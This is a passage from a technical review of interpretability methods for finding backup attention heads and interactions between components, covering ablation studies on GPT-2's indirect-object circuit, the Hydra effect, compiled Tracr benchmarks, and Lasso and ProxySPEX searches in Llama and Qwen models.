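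A more serious limitation is the assumption that each receiver connects directly to the output, with no further gate in between. The H-P-B example, in which a behaviour needs H together with P or B, violates this assumption and is easy to plant in the same kind of network. If H writes 2, P and B write 1 each, and the MLP computes ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x − 3), the output is 1 when H and at least one of P and B are intact, and 0 otherwise.

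Since neither noising nor denoising detects P or B alone, the combined version of ACDC would delete whichever of the two it tested first, as the original does. Combined EAP would miss all three heads, including H, because the curve is flat at both x = 4 (every head intact) and x = 0 (no head intact). Chen and colleagues' planted networks contain only single gates, so they do not cover this case.

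### Looking for gates in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues also applied the combined method to GPT-2 small on tasks involving indirect objects, Greater-Than and grammatical agreement. The true gates in GPT-2 small are unknown, so the evidence is indirect. Removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges, as expected if noising misses backups, which then stay in the model. The gap was largest for EAP, the method that finds no OR edges under noising.

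The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For each method, Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. With 5,000 edges per circuit on the indirect object task, switching from noising to the combined method reduced the average disagreement by about 510 edges for Edge Pruning, 127 for ACDC and 15 for EAP. Even the largest reduction is modest, since two circuits of this size can disagree on up to 10,000 edges. Averaging two masks would also make Edge Pruning more stable even in a model without OR gates. Comparing the combined mask with an average of two noising masks would show how much of the improvement comes from finding redundant edges.

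Faithfulness improved little, except for EAP. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones.

Better support for the labels comes from comparing them with the roles earlier researchers had assigned to GPT-2's heads. In the ACDC circuits for indirect objects, the edges into an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same role, as one would expect of backups, while those into an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles.

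The number of edges with each label is less informative. The rule mislabels some ADDER edges as AND if the noising circuit is larger than the denoising circuit, and as OR if it is smaller. Chen and colleagues therefore aim for circuits of equal size. But when two circuits are the same size, the number of edges found only in the first always equals the number found only in the second, so the rule labels as many edges AND as OR whatever the model contains. The nearly equal numbers they report for ACDC may reflect this choice, and they are not evidence of how common redundancy is in GPT-2.

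### Planted functions with and without a hierarchy

Butler and colleagues tested whether the boosted trees in ProxySPEX depend on a hierarchy among interactions, using functions with known interactions instead of networks. They chose ten random sets of five features and built two functions from them. In the first, only these ten sets had non-zero Fourier coefficients. In the second, every subset of each set also had a non-zero coefficient. They drew all the coefficients at random between −1 and 1, then trained boosted trees, a random forest, a neural network and a LASSO on the same masked samples.

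Boosted trees predicted the hierarchical function much better than the other methods did, but they did poorly on the function without a hierarchy, even though it is far sparser, with ten coefficients compared with about 300. In the sparser function, a split on any one feature is useless until the tree has also split on the other four features in its set.

However, predictive accuracy is a poor measure of how many planted sets a method has found. A set of five has 31 non-empty subsets, and in the hierarchical function the coefficients of all 31 have the same average size. The ten full planted sets therefore account for about 3% of the variation in the output, and a method could miss all ten and still reach an R² of about 0.97. Counting the planted sets among the recovered coefficients would be a more direct test.

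Redundant groups of heads satisfy the hierarchy, so the simulations suggest that boosted trees are a reasonable choice for finding small redundant groups, provided the model still works with half of its heads ablated.

### Compiled programs contain few interactions

Planting interactions by hand produces very small networks. *InterpBench* (2024) provides a larger test bed of 86 transformers trained to contain known circuits. On these, ACDC identified the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, but was statistically indistinguishable from EAP with integrated gradients. *InterpBench* describes the collection as a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that fails there will also fail on advanced language models. Passing is a minimum requirement, since a method that passes may still fail on a model with more redundancy.

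The InterpBench repository also includes 129 programs for Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT, the difference between a component's noising and denoising effects, for all 129. In 99 programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

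This happens because Tracr gives each variable in the program its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its variable. If those operations use nothing else that differs between the two prompts, the component's effect is the same whether the rest of the model is clean or corrupted, and INT is zero.

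An interaction can arise when one operation combines two variables that both change. Suppose a program outputs 1 if a first count is greater than a second, and the counts are 5 and 3 on the clean prompt and 2 and 6 on the corrupted one. When the first count is noised, the program compares 2 with 3 and the output falls from 1 to 0, so the noising effect is 1. When it is denoised, the program compares 5 with 6 and the output stays at 0, so the denoising effect is 0. INT is therefore 1. Combining changing variables in this way is much harder to avoid in a trained model.

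A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on most of these programs. ACDC perfectly recovered the circuits of two Tracr programs, one that computes proportions and one that reverses lists, when it replaced ablated values with zeros. When it used values from other inputs instead, its score fell from 1 to 0.68 on the first program and 0.20 on the second. A score of 1 means that it separates true edges from false ones perfectly.

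Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of compiled models probably do not reflect the interactions in real transformers. Their measurement does not cover the 86 trained transformers, whose variables need not occupy separate subspaces. A zero INT also does not strictly rule out redundant pairs, since INT is zero for P in the H-P-B example. Still, a programmer has little reason to compute the same variable twice, so compiled programs are unlikely to contain backups unless someone adds them deliberately, for example by duplicating a step of a program and joining the two copies with an OR gate.

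## The backup heads of one closely studied circuit in GPT-2

Compiled programs rarely contain backups, so a realistic test of these methods needs a trained model with known backups. The usual choice is GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model performs indirect object identification (IOI). In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John then hands a drink to someone, whose name the model must predict. The correct answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues found the backups by knocking out a group of heads that they already believed did the same job.

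### How the circuit chooses a name

GPT-2 small gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A model could find that name by listing the names, discarding any that appears twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attribute this procedure to 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
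| Duplicate token | 3 | signal at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Induction | 4 | signal the same repetition, using the previous token heads' marks |
| S-inhibition | 4 | steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | attend to "Mary" from the last word and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | raise the right name's logit when the name movers are missing |

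Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. This technique replaces a head's output with its value from another prompt, but only along the direct route to the logits, and keeps all other heads fixed. The resulting change in the logits is the head's direct effect, which excludes any effect through later heads. The researchers called the three heads with the largest positive direct effects name movers.

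### One knockout reveals eight backups

Most groups contain several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out the three they had found together, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated path patching with the name movers still knocked out. Eight heads outside the other groups now had direct effects above 2%, a threshold they admit was arbitrary, and they labelled these the backups. Only four of the eight behave like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and two attend mainly to "John". The negative name movers also contributed to the recovery by lowering the right name's logit less than before, and one began to raise it.

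The knockout took one query, although GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible groups of three heads. One query was enough only because researchers already knew which heads did similar work, so this approach can't find groups that nobody suspects.

There is evidence that such groups exist. To test whether the circuit responds to the loss of heads as the full model does, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both and compared the scores. The scores were similar when they removed random subsets or whole groups. But a greedy search found subsets for which the scores differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

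### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

They ablate one whole layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. Before and after each ablation, they measure how much every layer directly adds to the logit of the model's top-ranked answer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed.

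After the ablation of a layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, but backups accounted for only part of this. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from these MLP layers. Self-repair therefore includes more than redundancy, since a behaviour can also survive because a component that opposes it has weakened.

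The benefit to the model is unclear, because nobody ablates its layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that tolerate the loss. They did not study individual heads, so their results do not show which heads compensate.

### How single-head scores rank the circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues rescored GPT-2 small's heads on 1,000 prompt pairs, replacing each head's output with its value from a matching sentence with three other names. The strongest name mover is L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting both from 0). Restoring it alone in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, its pure effect. Its interaction with the rest of the model is −2.281, so ablating it in the intact model lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. This is why L9H9 ranked first under denoising but only twelfth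 under noising in the earlier comparison.

Another name mover, L9H6, falls from 2nd to 142nd of 144, because ablating it raises the logit difference by 0.473. The four backups that resemble name movers fall from 4th to 20th, 5th to 15th, 6th to 21st and 12th to 128th. Three of them would still be in the top 26, so noising hides L9H6 more completely than it hides most of these backups.

Denoising has the opposite weakness. It places only one of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, while noising places all nine there. These heads help identify which name to avoid. Restoring them does not help when the corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John, because the name movers have no "Mary" to copy.

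Ablating heads together shows which ones depend on each other. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with one of those nine earlier heads have negative cross-interactions, as expected of heads that work in a chain. The table shows how each backup's effect changes when all three name movers are ablated.

| Backup | Damage from ablating it, name movers intact | Damage, name movers ablated | Cross-interaction |
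|---|---|---|---|
| L9H0 * | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| L10H1 * | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| L10H10 * | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| L10H6 * | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| L9H7 | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| L11H9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |

\* Behaves like a name mover.

Three of the four backups that behave like name movers barely change. More than half of the backups' total change comes from L11H2, which switches from harming the behaviour to helping it. The negative name mover L10H7 goes from −1.25 to +0.27, a larger change than all eight backups combined. Much of the self-repair in this circuit therefore comes from weaker opposition to the behaviour, as in the larger model that McGrath and colleagues studied.

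### Ablating more heads can do less damage

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated whole sets of heads. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating more heads in GPT-2 can therefore do less damage, which violates the group-testing searches' assumption that damage is monotone.

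The other 118 heads cause this reversal. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so their effect switches from supporting the correct name to supporting the wrong one.

A search with yes/no answers might still handle this case. If the intact logit difference is close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, both ablations push it to zero or below, and any reasonable threshold would count the behaviour as destroyed both times. Negative name movers such as L10H7 are a more serious problem. Ablating L10H7 in the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25, which could hide the damage from other heads in the same query. Once the name movers are gone, ablating it does damage instead, so L10H7 resembles the hybrid items of group testing.

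### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn Wang and colleagues' knockout into a general procedure. The experimenter first supplies a primary set, such as the three name movers, and then ranks the remaining heads in five steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each remaining head alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
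4. Ablate each remaining head along with the primary set and record the further change.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the heads by this growth.

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. The calculation does not require the correct answer. In the H-P-B example, with P as the primary set, B ranks first because ablating it has no effect unless P is removed. H scores zero because ablating it has the same effect with or without P.

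Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be detected without also measuring the model with the primary set ablated. Let q be 1 when the primary set is intact and 0 when it is ablated, and let b be the activation of a possible backup. Suppose the model adds q + (1 − q)b times a fixed vector to its logits. While q is 1, b has no effect on the logits, so the backup's gradient and ablation effect are both zero. An idle head with the same activation has identical measurements. Any score based only on a head's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore be the same for both heads, although only the backup matters once q is 0.

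The proof does not cover scores that compare heads with each other. In this construction, the mixed second derivative with respect to q and b is not zero, even in the intact model. On GPT-2, ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers recovers the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation, without ablating anything.

The method takes 2n + 2 queries for n candidate heads. GPT-2 small has 141 candidates once the name movers are excluded, so it needs 284 queries. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU. The method doesn't need to test subsets of the primary set separately, because the change in a head's effect on the logits includes its interactions of every order with that set. This follows from an identity related to the earlier decomposition theorems.

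### How well it finds the backups

Gong and colleagues measure success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5.

| Score used to rank heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
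| Growth in attribution patching | 0.911 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers | 0.93 |
| Growth in attribution patching with GradDrop | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, which also helps gradient-based methods. Plain attribution patching reaches 0.911 with one forward and one backward pass per prompt in each state, although it needs a score for the task. This supports the suggestion that recomputing gradients after an ablation can reveal a dormant backup.

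Despite the AUC of 0.941, the first eight heads in the list include only four of the eight backups, and the first 20 include six. The test also favours methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads without removing anything, using attention patterns, copying behaviour and small direct effects. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

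To test whether any similar disruption would expose the backups, they searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the name movers in damage, change in output and depth. When these groups replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the choice of primary set matters greatly. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the AUC to 0.74, but supplying only one of the three name movers still gave 0.94.

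The evidence from eight other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads in each model as the primary set, then ablated them together with the ten heads that their method ranked highest. This did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as ablating the primary set with ten random heads. But heads that matter in the intact model would also pass this test, and in three of the eight models, the heads chosen by single ablation did more damage when removed. None of these models has a documented set of backups to check against.

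### The primary set has to come from somewhere

Conditional co-ablation finds the missing parts of a circuit that is already partly known. In GPT-2, denoising could have supplied the starting point, since it ranks the three name movers as the top three heads. Noising ranks them 10th, 12th and 142nd, so an experimenter using it would probably start with other heads.

Without any candidates, the experimenter could test every pair of heads, treating each head in turn as a primary set of one. GPT-2 small has only 10,296 pairs, and at the speed Gong and colleagues report, testing them all would take under four minutes. But some backups respond only when more than one head is removed. For example, L11H2 has a cross-interaction of 0.01 with L9H9 alone and 0.60 with all three name movers. As before, testing pairs would also miss a fully redundant group of three.

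### Do the documented backups compensate?

The two 2026 papers seem to disagree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues find almost no cross-interaction between the name movers and three of the documented backups, L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10. Gong and colleagues find strong compensation. In their experiments, the logit difference is 2.57 before ablation. Ablating the name movers lowers it by 0.28 and ablating the eight backups lowers it by 0.30, but ablating all 11 heads together lowers it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the two separate drops.

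The disagreement shrinks when both papers' results are expressed in the same way. In Gong and colleagues' data, the average damage from ablating one backup grows from 0.046 to 0.102 once the name movers are removed, an increase of 0.056. The average increase in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data is 0.13. Gong and colleagues thus find less compensation than Vaidyanathan and colleagues do when it is measured one head at a time by logit difference.

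The joint effect is large partly because the backups also compensate for one another. With the name movers removed, the damage from ablating each backup separately adds up to 0.82, but ablating all eight together causes damage of 1.02. A head can therefore contribute to the repair even if removing it alone changes little.

This doesn't remove the disagreement completely. Six of the eight backups are among the 20 heads with the most growth, so at least one of the three disputed heads must be too. When Gong and colleagues divide the two effects instead of subtracting them, all eight backups are in the top 20.

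The choice of metric is the most likely explanation. Conditional co-ablation measures changes across the whole vocabulary, and less than 1% of each backup's effect on this measure lies in the direction that separates the two names. A head's effect could therefore grow a lot without changing the logit difference. Direct and total effects can also differ. The backups' combined direct contribution to the logit difference rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers are removed, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure total effects, which include the reactions of later heads. All three disputed heads have a negative name mover in a later layer, which could cancel part of any increase.

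**Ablation type.** Gong and colleagues normally replace outputs with zero, which Mueller notes is not generally considered principled. Their AUC rises to 0.96–0.97 when they use averages, randomly chosen activations or random noise instead, so the ranking doesn't depend on zeros. However, these replacements are based on ordinary IOI prompts. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, an ablated name mover still copies a name, but from a different sentence. If some backups respond to the absence of any copied name, zeros would activate them, but a name from another sentence might not.

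Gong and colleagues use 96 prompts from one template, in which the right answer is always the first name. The reanalysis uses a dataset with 15 templates and the names in either order. Two other phrasings gave AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92, so wording alone probably explains little of the disagreement, although effect sizes could vary even if the ranking is stable. Measuring the three disputed heads by logit difference, with both types of ablation and the same prompts, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the metric.

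## Random and grouped ablation tested on large language models

GPT-2 small has so few heads that an experimenter can test every pair. Models with billions of parameters can have a thousand heads or more, and far more neurons, so researchers have tried to save queries by ablating many components at once. Most were looking for single components with large effects, but Butler and colleagues used random ablations to measure how heads interact.

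### Grouped patching against gradients

In an early systematic comparison published in 2024, Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching and AtP\*, its corrected version, against three methods that patch components in groups. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

Subsampling puts each component into a random set with a fixed probability and patches the whole set. After many runs, a component's score is the average damage from sets that include it minus the average damage from sets that leave it out. The Blocks method shuffles the components into fixed blocks, patches each block as a unit, and then tests the members one by one, starting with the most damaging block. The Hierarchical method nests small blocks inside larger ones, so the search can postpone larger blocks that do little damage. If every block splits into B parts, finding one important component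 among N takes about B log N / log B runs. This number is smallest when B is close to 2.7, so the method splits each block into three.

The goal was to find the K components with the largest individual effects. Each method ranks the components, and the experimenter then patches them one at a time in that order until all K are found. Each method is measured by the total number of forward passes it needs, including those used for the ranking. With a perfect ranking that took no passes to produce, the total would be K. If a method ranks one of the top ten components 5,000th, finding all ten takes at least 5,000 passes.

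All three grouped methods beat patching components one at a time in random order, but attribution patching clearly beat all three. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text. Kramár and colleagues still suggest trying Blocks or Subsampling on coarser components, such as whole layers, because they are less sure that a gradient estimate is accurate there.

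The comparison provides no evidence about jointly necessary groups, because the target was individual effects. The grouped methods also assume additivity. Kramár and colleagues work out what happens to Subsampling when pairs interact but larger sets do not. The expected score of component i is then

D(i) + q Σ xINT({i, j}), summed over all other components j,

where D(i) is the damage from patching i alone, xINT is the cross-interaction and q is the probability of patching each component. They treat the second term as bias, which is a good reason to keep q small, and they found that rates above 3% consistently performed worse. For a redundant head, however, the second term is the entire signal, so a low rate hides it, just as it does in a Lasso fit.

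### A bound on what the gradient missed

Kramár and colleagues also use their check with random subsets to bound the size of any effects that attribution patching missed. They set aside the components with the highest estimates, then compare the average damage from subsets with and without each remaining component. Their null hypothesis is that the component's effect is at least θ, rather than the usual hypothesis of no effect. The smallest θ that is rejected for every remaining component is an upper bound on the largest effect the method missed.

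For example, suppose the experimenter patches 1,000 subsets at a rate of 3%, and the damage varies between subsets with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each component is in about 30 subsets, so the difference between its average damage when patched and when not patched has a standard error of about 0.019. If the two averages are equal, the experimenter can rule out an effect above about 0.045 with 99% confidence. A bound that covers every component is the largest of the individual bounds.

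On a single prompt pair in Pythia-12B, with the top 1,024 components set aside, the check found the largest missed component fairly early. Across many prompt pairs, there was no large miss, and the bound kept tightening as the sample grew. This took far fewer passes than verifying 1,024 components on every pair.

The bound applies to each component's individual effect, so a redundant pair can go undetected. Testing random halves of the components would expose such a pair, but at the 1% and 3% rates that Kramár and colleagues used for Subsampling, a given pair falls into the same subset in only about one in 10,000 or one in 1,100 queries, respectively.

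### Linear models of many ablations

A linear fit can also predict the effect of ablating a set of components. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call this task component attribution. Their method, COAR, ablates random sets of a fixed size and fits one weight per component by ordinary regression, separately for each input. To predict the score when a new set is ablated, it adds up the weights of the components left intact. They acknowledge that it is unclear in advance why a sum should describe a nonlinear network, and they test the predictions on sets not used in the regression.

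Shah and colleagues ran most of their tests on image classifiers. For one of these, ResNet-50, the components are 22,720 convolutional filters, small pattern detectors that each scan the image. They ran 100,000 queries per image, each ablating 5% of the filters. COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured scores, while predictions made by adding up the effects of ablating each filter alone had a correlation of 0.34.

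The lower figure is direct evidence against additivity. The network always gives the same output for the same image and ablation, so the single effects contain no measurement noise. If effects added, their sum would predict every joint ablation perfectly. COAR does better because its weights describe what a filter contributes when about 5% of the others are already missing, as they are in the ablations it has to predict. Even so, a correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variation. Some of the rest is estimation error, since the regression has fewer than five queries per weight, and some must be interaction.

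The weights are still good enough to find filters that matter for a particular task. Ablating eight filters chosen by COAR lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Shah and colleagues report that COAR also makes useful predictions for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) adapted COAR to attention heads. They tested ten models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on naming the main object in a photograph. To ablate a head, they substituted an average for the image information it reads. Ablating one head at a time revealed little, since in 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. But a linear fit to group ablations explained on average more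 than 77% of the variation in every model.

Another measurement by Kim and colleagues is evidence against additivity, although the linear fit seems to support it strongly. They set the score to 0 with all heads ablated and 1 with all heads intact. They counted how many top heads must be restored to the ablated model to raise the score above 0.8, and how many must be removed from the intact model to lower it below 0.2. If effects added, the two counts would be equal, because removing heads that contribute 0.8 alone would leave 0.2. Many more heads had to be removed than restored, and the gap grew with model size. They suggest that the models have redundant heads and that larger models have more of them. A linear fit can therefore explain most of the variation across random ablations even though other heads partly replace the most important ones.

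### Finding five heads with 100 queries

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, by Bair, Xu and colleagues, uses the Lasso to find the attention heads that a capability depends on in six language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They assume sparsity and additivity, but say that additivity need only hold for the few important heads, near the model's normal performance.

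Each query sets a random selection of heads to zero and measures accuracy on about 100 problems. The best results came from a stratified design, which ablates every head about equally often, at low rates of 1% to 5% depending on the model and task. Bair and colleagues used 100 queries at a rate of 2% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each query ablated about 20 of the 1,024 heads, and each head was ablated in only about two queries. Fewer than 4% of all pairs were ablated together in any query, so the data contain almost no information about interactions.

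They then ablated the five heads with the largest estimated effects and measured accuracy on the full test sets. The table shows the results in percent for GSM8K and for MBPP, a set of programming problems.

| Model | Heads | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, five heads ablated | MBPP, intact | MBPP, five heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 32.9 | 10.1 | 32.2 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 65.7 | 24.8 | 46.2 | 35.8 |
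| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 78.5 | 37.8 | 58.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 512 | 63.5 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 784 | 82.6 | 22.1 | 37.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1,920 | 45.8 | 22.5 | 36.0 | 0.0 |

Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by at most 3.7 points. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 6 points. Replacing the chosen heads' outputs with averages lowered accuracy nearly as much as replacing them with zeros. The effect also carries over between tests of the same skill. Ablating the heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points.

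Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate their capabilities in fewer heads, but the maths results don't support this when the drop is measured as a share of the original score. The three Llama models lost 69%, 62% and 52%, from smallest to largest, and the Qwen models lost 50%, 73% and 51%. For programming, the model family matters much more than size.

The effect on general benchmarks is also small partly because Bair and colleagues removed what they call universal heads from the lists. Ablating a universal head damages many tasks at once. Llama-3.1-8B has three, all in its first two layers. Ablating just one of them lowered the average of the two maths scores by 81 points, which makes it a critical head in the group-testing sense. The universal heads help explain why low ablation rates work. About 94% of queries leave all three intact at a 2% ablation rate, compared with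 12.5% at a 50% rate.

### What the savings leave out

Bair and colleagues compared the Lasso with two searches that test heads individually. One-shot greedy search ablates each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads alone and takes the five with the largest effects. Full greedy search ablates the head with the largest effect, tests all the others again with that head missing, and repeats until it has five. The table shows the drop in score after ablating the five heads, with the number of queries in brackets.

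| Task | Full greedy | One-shot greedy | Stratified Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.4 (5,120) | 47.9 (1,024) | 48.4 (100) |
| Programming | 20.0 (5,120) | 17.0 (1,024) | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.9 (1,024) | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 (5,120) | 43.4 (1,024) | 34.5 (100) |

A version of the Lasso that ablates heads independently at random needed 100 to 400 queries and did worse on three of the four tasks.

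The query counts imply a saving of about fiftyfold, but they cover only the final setting. To choose the number of queries and the ablation rate, Bair and colleagues run the search at several settings and keep the one whose heads do the most damage when ablated. Their recommended starting grid has 100, 200 or 300 queries at each of three rates, a total of 1,800 queries, which is more than ablating every head once would take. The method therefore saves queries only if the experimenter already knows a good setting, and the best setting differed between tasks and between models.

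The Lasso also finds few of the same heads as one-by-one ablation. For maths, the Lasso's top five heads included only 33% of the one-shot search's top five after 100 queries and 53% after 300. Bair and colleagues explain that only two heads matter much. Ablating just these two lowers GSM8K accuracy by 35 points. The other three places in the top five go to heads with small effects, which either method can easily misrank. Earlier work on arithmetic had identified the same two important heads, one attending to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

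This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit all the results. When Bair and colleagues ablated the Lasso's top maths heads cumulatively, the drop was 28.1 points with one head, then 30.7, 33.8, 39.6 and 48.4 with all five. If the effects were additive and the ranking were right, each head would add less damage than the one before. Instead, the second head added only 2.6 points and the fifth added 8.8. Either the ranking is wrong or the later heads matter more once the earlier ones are gone.

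Full greedy search beat one-shot search by 7.5 points on maths and 15.9 on rhyming. It retests every head after each removal, so it can detect when a backup head has begun to matter. However, retesting also gives it more chances to correct a noisy measurement, so the gap can't be attributed to interactions alone.

On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, ablating the top five heads found by each method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only 0.5 to 3.2 points. The knowledge may be spread over many heads or stored in MLP layers. It may also depend on redundant heads, which all of these searches can miss. In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, ablating a single head reduced accuracy to near chance on WMDP and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Because the two tests have the same multiple-choice format, Bair and colleagues suspect that the head handles the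 format and not the knowledge.

Other researchers have adopted the method. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a paper on communication between models through their internal activations, ranks 1,152 heads using 200 queries, ablating about 5% of them in each query. It describes the additive model as a "ranking heuristic" and does not assume that heads act independently.

### Interactions among 96 heads

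Butler and colleagues took a very different approach with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, studying only three consecutive layers (96 heads) at a time. They ran 5,000 queries, each ablating a random half of those heads, so every pair was ablated together in about 1,250 queries. Because the other 29 layers stayed intact, a typical query ablated 48 heads, less than 5% of the model's total. Restricting the search to a few layers is therefore one way to get many joint ablations without breaking the model.

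The score was accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Each query took about 1.7 seconds on one GPU, so 5,000 took roughly two and a half hours. Butler and colleagues fitted both a Lasso and ProxySPEX, their tree-based method for recovering interactions, to the same data. They used each fit to choose which heads to keep when pruning to a given number. With the Lasso, they kept the heads with the largest weights. The ProxySPEX fit includes interactions, so the value of keeping one head depends on which others remain, and they chose the heads by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no choices. A third method tried 5,000 random sets of the required size and kept the best.

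They tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions, at three levels of pruning in the first, middle and last three layers. ProxySPEX consistently had the highest accuracy. Because both fits used the same queries, the comparison with the Lasso isolates the value of modelling interactions better than any other experiment described here. But each question accounts for 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, and all the comparisons use the same 111 questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

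The Fourier coefficients also show that interactions accounted for a markedly larger share of the variation in the deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. These heads cannot feed into each other, so they must interact through later computation that uses their combined output.

Part of this may come from the measurements. To compensate for missing heads, Butler and colleagues multiply each layer's attention output by the ratio of total to intact heads. Ablating one head therefore amplifies the layer's remaining heads, which creates within-layer interactions even if the heads' original effects add. Accuracy can also create apparent interactions, as probabilities do, because it changes only when the model changes its answer. Neither explanation obviously accounts for the growth with depth. Repeating the analysis with logit differences and without the rescaling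 would show how much of it remains.

### A comparison on unequal terms

Bair and colleagues compared their Lasso directly with ProxySPEX on GSM8K, again by ablating the five heads that each method ranked highest in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Heads searched | Queries | Drop on GSM8K | Drop on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 41.9 | 61.2 |
| Lasso | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 | 61.2 |
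| Lasso | 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 | 46.1 |

The Lasso matched ProxySPEX with fewer queries while searching ten times as many heads, and Bair and colleagues conclude that they don't need to model interactions for their purpose. But ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the queries that Butler and colleagues used for 96 heads. It also had less than half of the smallest number of queries in their comparisons on text and images, which was 2n log₂ n, or 1,264 here. With so few queries, ProxySPEX has little chance of estimating interactions well.

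Searching only layers 14 to 16, on the other hand, helped ProxySPEX, because the two heads that matter most for maths are in layers 15 and 16. An experimenter who didn't already know this would have had to search the other layers too.

The results are also noisy. Elsewhere, Bair and colleagues report an average drop of 52.4 points for their method with 300 queries, compared with 41.1 here, a difference far larger than the gap between the two methods. Any method that finds the two dominant heads will do well on this test, so the test could hardly reveal an advantage from modelling interactions.

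### Locating a capability and removing it

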